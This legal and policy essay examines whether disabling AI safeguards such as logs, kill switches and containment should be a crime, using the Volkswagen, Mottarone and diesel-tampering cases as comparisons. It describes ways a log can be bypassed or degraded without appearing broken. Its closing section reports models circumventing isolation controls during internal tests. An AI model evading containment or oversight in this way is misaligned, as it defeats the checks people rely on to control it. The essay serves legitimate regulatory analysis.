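From about 2006 to 2015, Volkswagen engineers put software into diesel cars that recognised when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test. The software let the pollution controls work fully during the test and turned them down on the road. Regulators call this a defeat device. Its AI equivalent would be a system that logs everything while an auditor is connected and much less afterwards.

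In the United States, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. Two employees went to prison there. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, received 40 months and a $200,000 fine. Oliver Schmidt, who ran the company's environmental office in Michigan and misled regulators about why the cars polluted so much, received seven years and a $400,000 fine.

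Both men pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Schmidt also pleaded guilty to a Clean Air Act crime, under the clause on false statements rather than the one on tampering. Schmidt, who lied about the device, spent longer in prison than the man who helped build it.

German prosecutors charged fraud, on the theory that customers had paid for legal cars and received illegal ones. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers. The former head of diesel development was sentenced to four and a half years and the head of drive electronics to two years and seven months. The other two got suspended sentences of 15 and 10 months (Euronews, *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal*, 2025). The trial had lasted almost four years (Connor, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, 2025). Within hours, a defence lawyer called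 the verdict wrong, according to *Urteil gegen Ex-VW-Manager* (2025), and the convicted managers appealed.

The case against Rupert Stadler, who ran Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, is closer to that of a colleague who finds logging switched off and leaves it that way. The Munich court accepted that he had not started the manipulation, but convicted him because he let the cars stay on sale for far too long. Germany's highest criminal court made the conviction final in December 2025, along with those of a former head of engine development and an engineer, as wallstreet-online's *Urteil gegen Ex-Audi-Chef ist rechtskräftig* reports. All three had confessed and received suspended sentences. Stadler's was a year and nine months, with a payment of €1.1 million.

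Because the charge was fraud, the Munich court measured the wrong by financial loss. It put the loss at €2.3 billion, mostly because the cars sold in the United States were worth only scrap value there once the manipulation came out. For cars sold in Germany, it counted a loss of 5 percent of their value. It did not count the extra pollution, which the emissions rules were meant to prevent. A fraud charge would also be hard to bring against an AI developer that disables a log, unless the developer had promised the log to customers who then lost money.

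These cases have also been slow. The scandal broke in September 2015, and by March 2026 a third trial, with five defendants, was under way in Braunschweig, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*. The court has provisionally halted the case against Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, because he is too ill to stand trial. He denies any criminal responsibility.

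### The blocked brake at Mottarone

After the Mottarone cable car crash, Italian prosecutors did bring a charge of removing a safeguard, but they lost it before trial.

On 23 May 2021, the pulling cable snapped on a cable car that climbed Mottarone, a mountain above Lake Maggiore. The cabin's emergency brake should have gripped the supporting cable, but it could not because staff had left a fork-shaped clamp on the brake. The cabin ran back down the line and fell. Fourteen people died, and a five-year-old boy survived.

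Gabriele Tadini, the technician in charge of the service, had blocked the brake because it kept locking for no apparent reason. Stopping the cable car for a proper repair would have cost the operator business. A police commander quoted by VareseNews (2021), a local news site, said that maintenance staff had come but had not fully solved the problem, and that the clamp stayed on to avoid further interruptions. He also said that all three men in custody had admitted it. But the judge who reviewed their detention found too little evidence that the operator's owner, Luigi Nerini, or the engineer responsible for the line, Enrico Perocchio, had known what Tadini was doing, according to MPR News' *Judge* (2021). She released both men and put Tadini under house arrest.

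Prosecutors used the aggravated form of article 437 because a disaster had followed. VareseNews reported in July 2021 that prosecutors were also investigating an attack on transport safety and, against Tadini alone, a false record. In 2023 they asked for a trial of eight defendants, according to VareseNews' *Strage del Mottarone, la Procura di Verbania chiede il rinvio a giudizio* (2023). Two of the eight were companies, the operator and Leitner, which maintained the line.

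In July 2024, a new judge, Rosa Maria Fornelli, asked the prosecutors to drop the intentional offences and every charge based on workplace safety law, leaving negligent disaster, manslaughter and injury (Tresca, 2024, *Per la tragedia del Mottarone chiesta la modifica dei capi d’imputazione*). The prosecutors refused, arguing that a judge at a preliminary hearing could not rewrite the case so drastically. In October, Fornelli sent the file back, and the preliminary hearing had to start again (Camurani, 2024, *Strage del Mottarone, da rifare l’udienza preliminare*). When the prosecutors closed their second investigation in March 2025, the charges no longer included removing safeguards but still included the transport-safety offence (Morandi, 2025, *Chiuse di nuovo le indagini per la tragedia della funivia del Mottarone*).

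The charge against Tadini, who had admitted blocking the emergency brake, may have failed because the people in the cabin were passengers. Article 437, the law against removing safety equipment, protects against disasters and accidents *at work*. Ferrovie.it (2025) reports that in a Milan case over a railway disaster, the court held that the rules at issue concerned the safety of rail traffic and the public, which it regarded as a different kind of risk from accidents at work. Italy's highest court had already taken that view of the Viareggio rail disaster. Judge Fornelli may have reasoned in the same way.

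Dropping workplace safety law also helped the companies, because Italian companies can be liable for manslaughter only if it results from a breach of workplace safety rules. Il Sussidiario, an Italian news site, predicted that the judge's request would clear both companies and reduce the charges against the individuals. By March 2025, the prosecutors had removed the companies from the main case.

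The criminal case ended on 18 September 2025 with three plea bargains. Tadini received four years and five months and Nerini three years and ten months. Reports of Perocchio's sentence differ. *A Verbania tre patteggiamenti e due proscioglimenti per la tragedia del Mottarone* (Camurani, 2025) gives four years and 11 months, while Lo Spiffero's *Mottarone, il prezzo della tragedia* gives three years and 11 months. The court cleared two Leitner managers. None of the three convicted men went to prison, because Italian law let them apply to serve their sentences under supervision in the community. The mothers of two young victims told VareseNews (2025) that they felt mocked. In 2026, state auditors demanded about €15 million from the three men for the loss the disaster had caused to public finances, but no hearing date had been set.

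A law against disabling AI safeguards must state whom each safeguard protects, and define that group broadly. A log might protect the developer's customers, the owner of a computer that the model breaks into, or the public. If the statute mentions only "users", an engineer who removes the containment that protects everyone else may have a defence like the one that seems to have worked in the Mottarone case.

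### The Justice Department's reversal on diesel trucks

In January 2026, the US Justice Department stopped bringing criminal cases under the Clean Air Act's tampering clause against people who disable vehicle diagnostics, although Congress had not changed the clause.

The diagnostics are a computer that monitors a vehicle's pollution controls and turns on the "check engine" light when one fails. Many owners of diesel trucks want to remove the controls because doing so can add power and save fuel. A mechanic who removes a filter usually has to reprogram the computer too, or it will detect the missing part and may limit the engine. The EPA estimated in 2020 that people had removed the controls from about 550,000 diesel pickups over the previous decade, according to CBS News.

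Under the Clean Air Act, as set out in the U.S. Code (2009), nobody may knowingly "remove or render inoperative" a vehicle's emissions device after sale, or sell a part whose main effect is to bypass or defeat one. This ban carries only civil penalties, so prosecutors seeking to imprison a mechanic used the Act's criminal tampering clause instead. They argued that a vehicle's diagnostic computer was a "monitoring device" that the Act "required to be maintained". The law firm Sidley, in *US EPA and DOJ Bring Criminal Prosecution for Tampering* (2018), called this reading aggressive. The clause is in the part of the Act on factories and power plants, and the EPA had mostly used it against plant owners who rigged their chimney tests.

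Trial courts accepted the prosecutors' reading. Tracy Coiteux, a repair-shop owner who was among those convicted, appealed to the federal court for the western states. Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Emissions Tampering* (2025) describes her case as the first appellate test of the theory. Her lawyers argue in the *USA v Coiteux appellate brief* (2025) that the Act does not require anyone to maintain the diagnostics, that these are not monitoring devices anyway, and that she had no fair notice that her conduct was a crime.

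In a memo obtained by CBS News, however, EPA lawyers found several ways in which the Act requires the diagnostics to be maintained, because Congress wanted vehicles to meet the limits in everyday use and not just when new. As for notice, an EPA fact sheet for the vehicle trade warned that knowingly tampering with a required monitoring device was a crime, but it repeated the disputed phrase from the statute.

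The appeals court had not ruled when Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to drop their pending cases. The order covered more than a dozen prosecutions and over 20 investigations, by CBS News' count. His memo adopted the theory that such tampering is only a civil violation. In public, the department cited its "enforcement discretion" and "avoiding overcriminalization", as quoted in National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). Andy Mergen, a former appellate lawyer at the department, called the memo "essentially a confession of error" in a case the department had won at trial, and doubted that it had followed the usual careful process.

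Politics also played a part. Savage (2025) had told a House committee that the tampering cases were a leading example of overreach in environmental enforcement. In November 2025, President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months for disabling emissions controls. But these cases had been a major enforcement area under both the first Trump administration and President Biden, according to E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’*.

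People already convicted got uneven relief. In March 2026, a court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts, an aftermarket parts company, and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley (2026), which represented the company. The government did not oppose the request. Lake was pardoned after he had served his time. Civil penalties remain for everyone, at $4,527 per defeat device sold and up to $45,268 per engine, according to Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won't pursue jail time for diesel deleting*.

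The dispute was about whether a diagnostic computer is a "monitoring device" and whether the law required anyone to maintain it. Nobody disputed that reprogramming one is tampering. An AI offence with the same wording would raise the same questions. Courts would have to decide whether a setting in a configuration file is a device, and whether the law "requires" a log that a Californian developer promised in its own safety framework and can drop by publishing a new one. A prosecutor might win on both points, but only after years of appeals and with the risk that a new administration concedes them.

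The reversal also leaves people unsure what is legal. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could in principle charge a mechanic for work he did in 2026, although he would argue that he had relied on the announcement. AI policy is at least as likely to change between administrations, and an engineer deciding whether to refuse an order needs to know more than the Justice Department's current position. A clearly worded law can't force a government to prosecute, but it makes it harder for a government to say that the conduct was never a crime.

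### How far the comparison with AI goes

The motives in these cases closely resemble those of an AI developer who disables a safeguard. May wanted coal, Tadini wanted to keep the cable car running, and Audi's engineers, according to the Munich court, wanted to avoid fitting larger tanks for the fluid that cleans the exhaust. None of them seems to have wanted to hurt anyone. A law that required intent to cause harm would not have covered any of them, nor would it cover an engineer who disables a safeguard to make her model respond faster.

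Disabling a safety device similarly causes harm only some of the time. The disabled monitor at Upper Big Branch caused no deaths, and Tadini had blocked the brake on several occasions before the cable snapped. Someone who does this repeatedly without harm has reason to think it is safe. This is the best argument for punishing the act before anything happens, though it doesn't show that the threat of punishment changes behaviour.

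The comparison is weaker for the safeguard itself. A methane monitor is a physical object and hardly changes from year to year. US rules set the gas levels at which it must act and require the mine to calibrate it at least every 31 days with a known mixture of methane and air. An inspector can apply the same mixture and see whether the power cuts out. AI developers have no equivalent of the known gas mixture. They may rewrite their logging software every week, move it to other machines, or replace three logs with one better one. If a developer goes from recording every request to recording half of them in more detail, it is not obvious whether the safeguard has become weaker or stronger.

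The verbs in these older laws are risky to copy into a law for AI developers. Almost nobody has an innocent reason to rewire a gas monitor in a mine, but people in software companies alter and remove safeguards as part of their ordinary work. Germany's "removes, alters or makes unusable" would cover much of a security team's routine work, and Section 8's "interfere with" is almost as broad. The Clean Air Act's "renders inaccurate" would work well for AI, because the test is whether the device still does its job.

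Volkswagen's software was easier to check than an AI system's safeguards are, so the case is limited evidence that the law can cope with software. Regulators approve a car model before anyone sells it, and its code then stays largely the same across thousands of identical vehicles. Outsiders could also test the cars. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to ordinary Volkswagens, drove them on public roads and compared the exhaust with the legal limit. An AI developer controls its system's safeguards from beginning to end. Outsiders can't buy a copy of its servers to test whether the logging works, and they see only what the developer shows them.

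Physical tampering also tends to leave evidence. Investigators at Mottarone could establish that the clamps had kept the brake from working. An engineer who disables logging can turn it back on with one edit, and the system then looks as it did before. But the tools that developers use to manage their code and settings normally record who changed what and when, whereas a clamp doesn't show who fitted it or when. If the change history survives, the case against the engineer could be easier to prove than the one against the managers at Mottarone, but she or her employer may be able to edit that history too.

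## Choosing between a crime and a civil penalty

Once the law requires a developer to keep a log, the simplest way to enforce the duty is to fine the company when the log is missing. A civil fine requires less proof than a criminal conviction, and a fine imposed by mistake doesn't send anyone to prison. A legislature that also wants to make the violation a crime should be able to explain why fines aren't enough.

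Supporters of criminal liability tend to make four claims: rich companies can treat fines as a cost of business, people are more careful when they could personally go to prison, an AI disaster could do more damage than any company can pay for, and someone who disables a safeguard has done wrong before anyone gets hurt. The first claim is weaker than it sounds, and the evidence for the second is thin. The fourth is the best reason to create a crime, but it supports only a narrow one.

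### Pricing in the fine

The AI Kill Switch Act would set maximum fines of $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. How severe those fines are depends on the finances of the company paying them. The $81 billion run rate in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) comes from Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator. A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so it makes a company look stronger than it is when growth is about to slow. Anthropic warns in the filing that its growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). Anthropic's actual revenue from July to September, $16.8 billion according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, is a more cautious basis for judging the fines.

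| Company | Revenue per day | $2 million as a share | $20 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its October 2026 run rate | $222 million | 0.9% | 9% |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $183 million | 1.1% | 11% |
| A company at the bill's $500 million threshold | $1.4 million | 146% | 1,460% |

If Anthropic went three weeks without a required shutdown control, the maximum fine would be $42 million, or about four and a half hours of revenue at the October rate. A company could decide that a faster launch was worth that. But the $20 million daily fine for defying an emergency order could take all of Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for as long as it held out, since PYMNTS gives the company's adjusted operating margin for the quarter as 11 percent, or about $20 million a day. For the smallest company that the bill covers, even the lower fine exceeds the model's daily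 revenue.

A flat fine can be trivial for one developer and ruinous for another. A legislature can fix that without creating a crime by setting the fine as a share of revenue. The EU's 3 percent maximum would be about $2.4 billion for a company with $81 billion in revenue. Criminal fines can also be smaller than civil penalties. Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a draft bill under which certain chatbot crimes would carry fines of up to $100,000 per offence, while developers who skipped federal evaluations could face at least $1 million a day without a conviction.

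A supporter of criminal liability can reply that a company discounts even a large fine by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a developer gains $5 million by switching off a log for 21 days and launching early. The maximum fine is $42 million, but the developer puts its chance of getting caught at 5 percent. The expected penalty is then 0.05 × $42 million, or $2.1 million, which is less than the developer gains by breaking the law.

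The legislature could remove the profit by raising the fine above $100 million, or the regulator could do so by raising the chance of detection to about 12 percent without changing the fine. Under this calculation, the two options are equally good, and the same reasoning applies to prison sentences. A 5 percent chance of two years in prison and a 20 percent chance of six months both come to an expected 1.2 months. Durlauf and Nagin hold this product of probability and sentence length constant to separate the effect of certainty from the effect of severity. People don't seem to respond equally to the two, which matters a good deal for the choice of penalty.

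### Prison, catastrophe and blame

Supporters also want managers to face personal risk, which a fine on the company does not create. Les Leopold, writing for the progressive news site Common Dreams, suspects that AI companies would quickly build effective controls if their top officers faced jail. Senator Chris Murphy says his bill on hacking by AI agents would force the heads of AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

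A civil law can also punish individuals. It could fine the manager or ban him from running an AI company for five years. The usual argument for a criminal penalty is that an employer can quietly reimburse a fine, unless the law forbids it, but cannot serve an employee's prison sentence. That argument is weaker against a ban, which would do a senior engineer most of the harm that a conviction would. Prison does add something, but a drafter should compare it with the toughest civil penalty available against individuals, rather than with a fine that only the company pays.

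The threat of lawsuits gives an AI developer too little reason to prevent the worst disasters, because the developer can't pay more than it has. If a model causes $300 billion of damage and its developer can pay $50 billion before going bankrupt, the other $250 billion costs the developer nothing extra. This is a good argument for requiring safeguards and punishing their removal before a disaster happens, but it gives little reason to choose a crime over a civil penalty. A civil fine for a missing log also applies before the disaster, and imprisoning an executive afterwards compensates nobody. A supporter of criminal liability could reply that when the possible harm is this large, the law should use every deterrent it has. That reply depends on whether prison deters in this setting, which is an empirical question.

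The remaining factor is blame. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in the column *On the Money*, compares AI executives with drunk drivers. Police arrest drunk drivers who have hit nobody, because driving drunk greatly increases the chance of an accident. Baker thinks companies that push ahead with testing without appropriate safeguards deserve the same treatment.

The analogy to drunk driving is imperfect. Researchers have measured how alcohol affects driving, and legislatures have used those measurements to set a limit that drivers can check themselves against. But nobody can say how much three weeks without a log raises the risk of a disaster. For most models the increase may be close to zero, so an engineer who thinks her log is useless might be right.

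I think the better reply is about who gets to decide.

A required log lets outsiders check the developer's judgement that its model is safe. An engineer who secretly turns the log off removes that check, even if she is right about the model. The Clean Air Act's tampering clause similarly does not require prosecutors to prove any pollution. This reasoning justifies punishing someone who disables a safeguard knowing that the law requires it, but not someone who breaks a log by accident, however dangerous the model.

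### What the deterrence studies found

The economics of the expected penalty treats certainty and severity alike, but most criminologists don't. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews the research and concludes that the certainty of getting *caught* deters people more than the severity of what follows. He singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing:

- A randomised trial tested ways of making people pay overdue court fines. The imminent threat of jail worked well, even when the jail term was short.
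- California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 percent lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction, a benefit that probably fell far short of the cost of the extra imprisonment.
- In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors sought much longer sentences for gun crimes by people with felony records. The researchers found no apparent deterrent effect.
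- In Florida, offending did not measurably fall when people turned 18 and began to face adult penalties.
- A national survey found that young men who reached adulthood put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

Nagin infers that lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence, whereas a short sentence may deter much better than none. Tyler (2024) ranks certainty first, then speed, then severity. By that ranking, the 20-year maximum in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act deters little more than two years would, and a prosecution that takes as long as Volkswagen's loses some of its deterrent effect.

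These studies are mostly of street crime. A well-paid engineer may plan more carefully than a teenager stealing cars, and she has more to lose. Nagin notes that an arrest alone can cost someone their social and economic standing, which would presumably matter more to her. The threat of a criminal case might therefore deter her more than it deters the people in his studies, but this is a guess.

The most thorough evidence on companies is less encouraging. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) searched 41 databases and other sources and included 265 studies, ranging from experiments to comparisons of official records. It grouped the studies by type of intervention and by whether they examined offending by individuals, by companies or across whole regions, then averaged the effects in each group. Of the 25 averages, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were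 statistically significant, and none of those four was for punishment alone.

The average correlation between punitive sanctions and lower offending was 0.03 for individuals and 0.08 for companies, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Chance could easily explain both. Combinations of different measures did slightly better, with statistically significant averages of about 0.10 for individuals and 0.11 for companies. The results for regulatory policy, which includes inspections, depended on the method. Eight studies comparing groups of companies found a substantial deterrent effect, but 18 correlational results on average linked regulatory policy to slightly more offending.

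A 2016 follow-up, *What Works?* by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, was more favourable to regulators. It pooled 80 effects from 58 studies, and of the single strategies it tested, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect.

These studies give reason to doubt that prison deters corporate offenders, but they do not show that it fails to. Most of the averages in the 2014 review rest on fewer than ten studies, and studies with weaker designs tended to find stronger effects. The review also counts civil and administrative violations as corporate crime, and it does not separately compare prison with fines, which is the comparison a drafter needs. A legislature that adopts a criminal offence but hires no inspectors is relying on the part of the scheme with the least evidence behind it.

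### What general criminal law already covers

A new offence would also be unnecessary if prosecutors could already charge the people it is aimed at. They can, but mostly only when somebody has lied, disobeyed an employer or caused harm.

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation, and defines damage to include impairing a system or its data. In 2017, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, an IT worker who sabotaged his employer's systems and backups before quitting, even though his job gave him full access. An engineer who destroys a kill switch against her company's wishes could face a similar charge.

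If a developer's manager approves disabling a safeguard, a hacking charge would probably fail, because the company owns the computers and can authorise what happens on them. A safeguard offence would have to protect other people from the company, which hacking law doesn't do because it is meant to protect the computers' owner.

The hacking law might still apply if the model then breaks into somebody else's network. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable when the intruder is an autonomous agent. The difficulty is intent. Leopold points out in Common Dreams that the company can say it had no idea what its program would do. California's AB 316 rules out a version of this excuse by barring defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. But the law applies only to civil cases, and defendants can still dispute whether they caused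 the harm or could have foreseen it.

Fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. A developer that sells a hospital a service with "complete audit logs", knowing that it has turned them off, may well be committing fraud. If the contract never mentions logs, the developer may not have deceived anyone.

Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction is also a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. This law would become more useful if the AI Kill Switch Act passed. The U.S. House bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security demand testimony under oath and would require a company to confirm that it had carried out an emergency order. A false confirmation could be a crime even though disobeying the order would be only a civil violation. But an engineer who turns off a log that no official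 asks about has not made a false statement by doing so.

Manslaughter requires a death, and the prosecutor must show that the accused's conduct caused it. That may be possible with a missing kill switch if, for example, a model was disrupting a hospital's systems, staff tried and failed to stop it, and a patient died in the extra hour of disruption. Causation is harder to show with a missing log. The log would have recorded the attack, but the patient would still have died unless monitoring software would have raised an alarm in time.

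Reckless endangerment is the closest existing crime that doesn't require harm. The Model Penal Code's version covers anyone who recklessly does something that places, or may place, another person in danger of death or serious injury. Removing the containment around a model known to attack hospitals might qualify. The engineer's three weeks without a log almost certainly would not, because a prosecutor would struggle to say who was in danger or from what. The offence also doesn't cover purely financial damage, such as losses from an attack that wipes a bank's records.

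The gap is therefore limited to people who disable a required safeguard with their employer's approval, tell no lies to the government or to customers, and are lucky enough that nothing provably dangerous happens. This may describe most cases, because companies have little reason to punish an employee for speeding up a launch.

### The costs of a crime

A criminal offence could make it harder to find out what went wrong. When a log fails, the engineers who run it can now write down what they did and why, so that the team can prevent a repeat. If that document could help convict one of them, they would have reason to consult a lawyer before writing it. In the United States, individuals can refuse to give evidence against themselves, though companies cannot. A civil scheme can reward candour more easily. Under the Kill Switch Act, voluntary disclosure and good-faith efforts to comply would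 be factors in setting the fine.

A criminal law could offer similar protection to people who report promptly, and prosecutors already take cooperation into account. But engineers have to trust a prosecutor's discretion before they speak, and many won't. Limiting the crime to *knowing* conduct helps more because it excludes honest mistakes.

The same limit would reduce the risk of driving people out of safety work. The engineers who maintain logs and kill switches are the most likely to be recorded as the author of a change that disables one. If a careless edit could send them to prison, some would prefer to work on another part of the product, or in another country. It is hard to guess how many would leave, but an offence that left safety teams short of staff would weaken the safeguards it was meant to protect.

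Even some supporters of criminal liability worry about selective prosecution. Baker doubts that the current US Justice Department would bring AI cases in the public interest, and expects it would more likely threaten to prosecute a company to extract a payment. He puts his hopes in state prosecutors instead. A government could also abuse civil penalties, and more easily, since it often doesn't need a jury to impose them. But a criminal investigation can ruin someone long before a jury hears the case.

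Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has a different objection. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he warns that a legal standard can become a "false baseline of safety", which companies settle for instead of competing to be safer. He also expects the rules to put American developers at a disadvantage against foreign ones outside US law. He is criticising the duty to have a kill switch, but criminal liability could make the first problem worse. If removing *any* safeguard were a crime, a developer that built ten would expose its staff to more risk of prosecution than one that built two. The offence should therefore cover only safeguards that the law specifically requires, leaving developers free to add or remove others. This limit doesn't address Thierer's concern about foreign competition, which applies to civil penalties as well.

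### Which penalty fits which case

Civil penalties suit most failures. If a software update breaks a log, a company designs a kill switch badly, or nobody can tell which of several teams let a network restriction lapse, the company should pay without anyone having to prove what a particular employee was thinking. A civil case can also restore the safeguard, which a conviction two years later can't do. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Attorney General could ask a court for relief against an ongoing or imminent violation.

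A criminal penalty is appropriate when someone without lawful permission disables a safeguard they know the law requires, or when someone defies an order to restore one. In both cases, the prosecutor can point to a specific choice by the accused, who had a clear way to avoid liability.

These can work together as a two-tier scheme:

- **Civil tier:** The company pays for any required safeguard that stops working, whatever the reason. The fine rises with turnover and falls if the company reports the failure quickly and fixes it.
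- **Criminal tier:** An individual who knowingly disables a required safeguard, or knowingly disobeys an order to restore it, faces prosecution and a short maximum sentence, perhaps the two years common in older tampering laws.

The fine-payment trial in Nagin's review offers some support for the second part of the criminal tier, since a short and nearly certain jail term made people obey an order they had been ignoring. Simpson and colleagues' finding that combined measures deter slightly better than single ones also gives it some support.

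An offence of defying orders is easier to prove than the direct offence and gives everyone a warning, but it wouldn't cover the engineer in the opening example. The log was back on before any regulator knew it was off, so nobody could have ordered her to restore it. To deter her, the legislature needs the direct offence too.

If a legislature initially has money for only a regulator or criminal enforcement, it should fund the regulator first. A regulator with the power to inspect logs can make civil penalties work without any crime on the books. Prosecutors without that help would depend on whistleblowers and luck to learn of violations.

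## Defining the safeguard and the forbidden act

The most workable definition is based on a safeguard's function, such as recording every command an agent runs, regardless of which software performs it. Disabling the safeguard then means stopping that function or impairing it by more than a stated amount. This definition needs careful drafting because simpler ones either miss the engineer who turned off the log or cover people doing routine maintenance.

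### Which controls the law protects

A legislature could list the protected safeguards in the statute. It could instead protect the safeguards each developer has filed with a regulator, or those a reasonable developer would have.

A list of protected controls gives the clearest warning. The U.S. House of Representatives bill on kill switches, for example, lists four shutdown functions. But it doesn't list logs, so a ban on disabling the listed controls would not cover the engineer in the opening example. Lists also go out of date. A statute that required "a record of each message a user sends" would suit a chatbot but miss most of what an agent does between messages. A listed control also may not exist in one place. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, written by an executive at a software vendor, argues that a large organisation runs thousands of models, agents and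 outside services, so it has no single switch. The article is about companies that use AI rather than those that develop it, but a court looking for "the kill switch" in a developer's data centre could have the same trouble.

Under the filing approach, each developer describes its own safeguards, and the crime is to disable one of them. California's SB 53 comes close to this, although developers publish their frameworks and the penalties are civil. The definition fits the developer's system, and an engineer can look it up, but it also gives companies a reason to file less. Suppose one developer files ten precise controls, while a rival files two and describes both as "appropriate monitoring". The first company's engineers could commit the crime in ten ways and the rival's in hardly any. The company can also change its filing. SB 53's 30-day publishing rule applies only to a "material modification",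 which the law doesn't define, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. If a criminal offence used the same wording, a company that switched off a log could argue that the change was too small to publish, or that it still had time to publish it.

Only the reasonable-developer standard covers a company that built no safeguards and filed nothing. The California Legislature supported the idea in the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the formal name of SB 53, which includes a finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but findings create no duties. In a criminal trial, the jury would have to decide what a reasonable developer does in an industry where only a few companies build the largest models. Each side would call an expert, and the engineer wouldn't know whether her log counted as a safeguard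 until the verdict. The standard is therefore better suited to civil penalties.

The US Federal Railroad Administration has dealt with a smaller version of this problem since 1989. It forbids people to disable safety devices on locomotives, and defines those devices mostly by function, as equipment that keeps the driver alert and obeying signals or that records data about the train's operation. According to its *Appendix C to Part 218*, the agency wanted a definition that would also cover future equipment. Parts of the industry objected that ordinary readers might not know what the definition covered. The agency kept it and added examples of devices it covers, such as event recorders and deadman controls, and devices it does not, such as radios and cab fans. The agency also offered to answer written questions about doubtful devices.

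An AI law could combine the approaches in a similar way:

- The statute names three functions, which are stopping the system, recording what it does and confining it.
- A regulator sets the minimum performance for each function, such as which events a log must record.
- Each developer registers the controls that perform those functions in its own systems.

Under this scheme, a developer gains nothing by registering fewer controls, because failing to register one for a required function is itself a breach that carries a civil penalty. Controls it adds voluntarily fall outside the offence. The scheme's weakness is that prosecutors could not use the offence until the regulator had written the performance rules, and the regulator might write them badly.

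### Removing, bypassing and failing to restore

Older tampering laws mostly define the forbidden act with lists of verbs. Six are worth considering for AI: remove, switch off, bypass, degrade, fail to install and fail to restore.

"Remove" and "switch off" are the easy verbs to define. An engineer removes a log by deleting the code that writes it and switches it off by changing a setting. But engineers also delete old logging code innocently, because a newer program has replaced it.

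Bypassing a safeguard leaves it in working order. If an engineer sends an agent's work through a server that the log doesn't cover, the log still records everything that reaches it, and an inspector who tests it will find nothing wrong. A statute that forbade only removing a safeguard or switching it off would not cover the engineer's act.

Degrading a safeguard covers any impairment short of complete failure. A log might record only 40 percent of commands, or an alarm might go to a mailbox that nobody reads. Of the six verbs, "degrade" most needs a threshold for liability.

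A drafter can cover these four verbs with one, "disable". The railway rule defines disabling as making a device "incapable of proper and effective action", or materially impairing how it functions, by any method, which suits software. An AI statute should add that a person can disable a safeguard by instructing somebody else, or an AI system, to do it. Engineers now leave many edits to AI coding agents, and one who tells an agent to remove the logging has made the same choice as one who removes it herself. The railway definition applies only to someone who acts "unlawfully", so a drafter who copies it must also state whose permission makes the act lawful.

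Failing to install a safeguard is an omission. The Clean Air Act's tampering clause covers it, but a factory operator who needs a chimney monitor knows what to buy. An AI developer may lack a safeguard because three teams each thought another was building it. The company should pay a civil penalty for that. It makes sense to prosecute an individual only for defying an order to install the safeguard.

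Making it an offence to fail to restore a safeguard raises the question of whether a colleague who notices that logging is off, and leaves it off, should be liable. The railway rule avoids this problem with separate prohibitions for the person who disables the device and for anyone who knowingly operates the train, or lets someone operate it, with the device disabled. A third prohibition applies to the railway company. All three carry civil penalties, and the individuals can also lose the right to do safety-sensitive work. Because operating a train is an act, the agency didn't need to impose a personal duty to repair the device.

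A legislature that wanted to punish more than defiance of orders could borrow this idea and make it a crime to knowingly keep a model running while a required safeguard is disabled. A loosely written ban would cover every employee who uses the model and knows the safeguard is off. A safer version would apply only to people with the authority to stop the model or restore the safeguard, and would give them a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, to do either.

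### Four events that look alike

A gap in a log or an open network connection has four possible explanations: someone disabled the safeguard, someone misconfigured it, nobody built it, or the model bypassed it. The offence is meant for people who disable safeguards, but the incidents that did most to make AI containment a political issue in 2026 mostly had other causes.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was mainly a case of models getting round containment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. It does not suggest that an employee disabled those controls.

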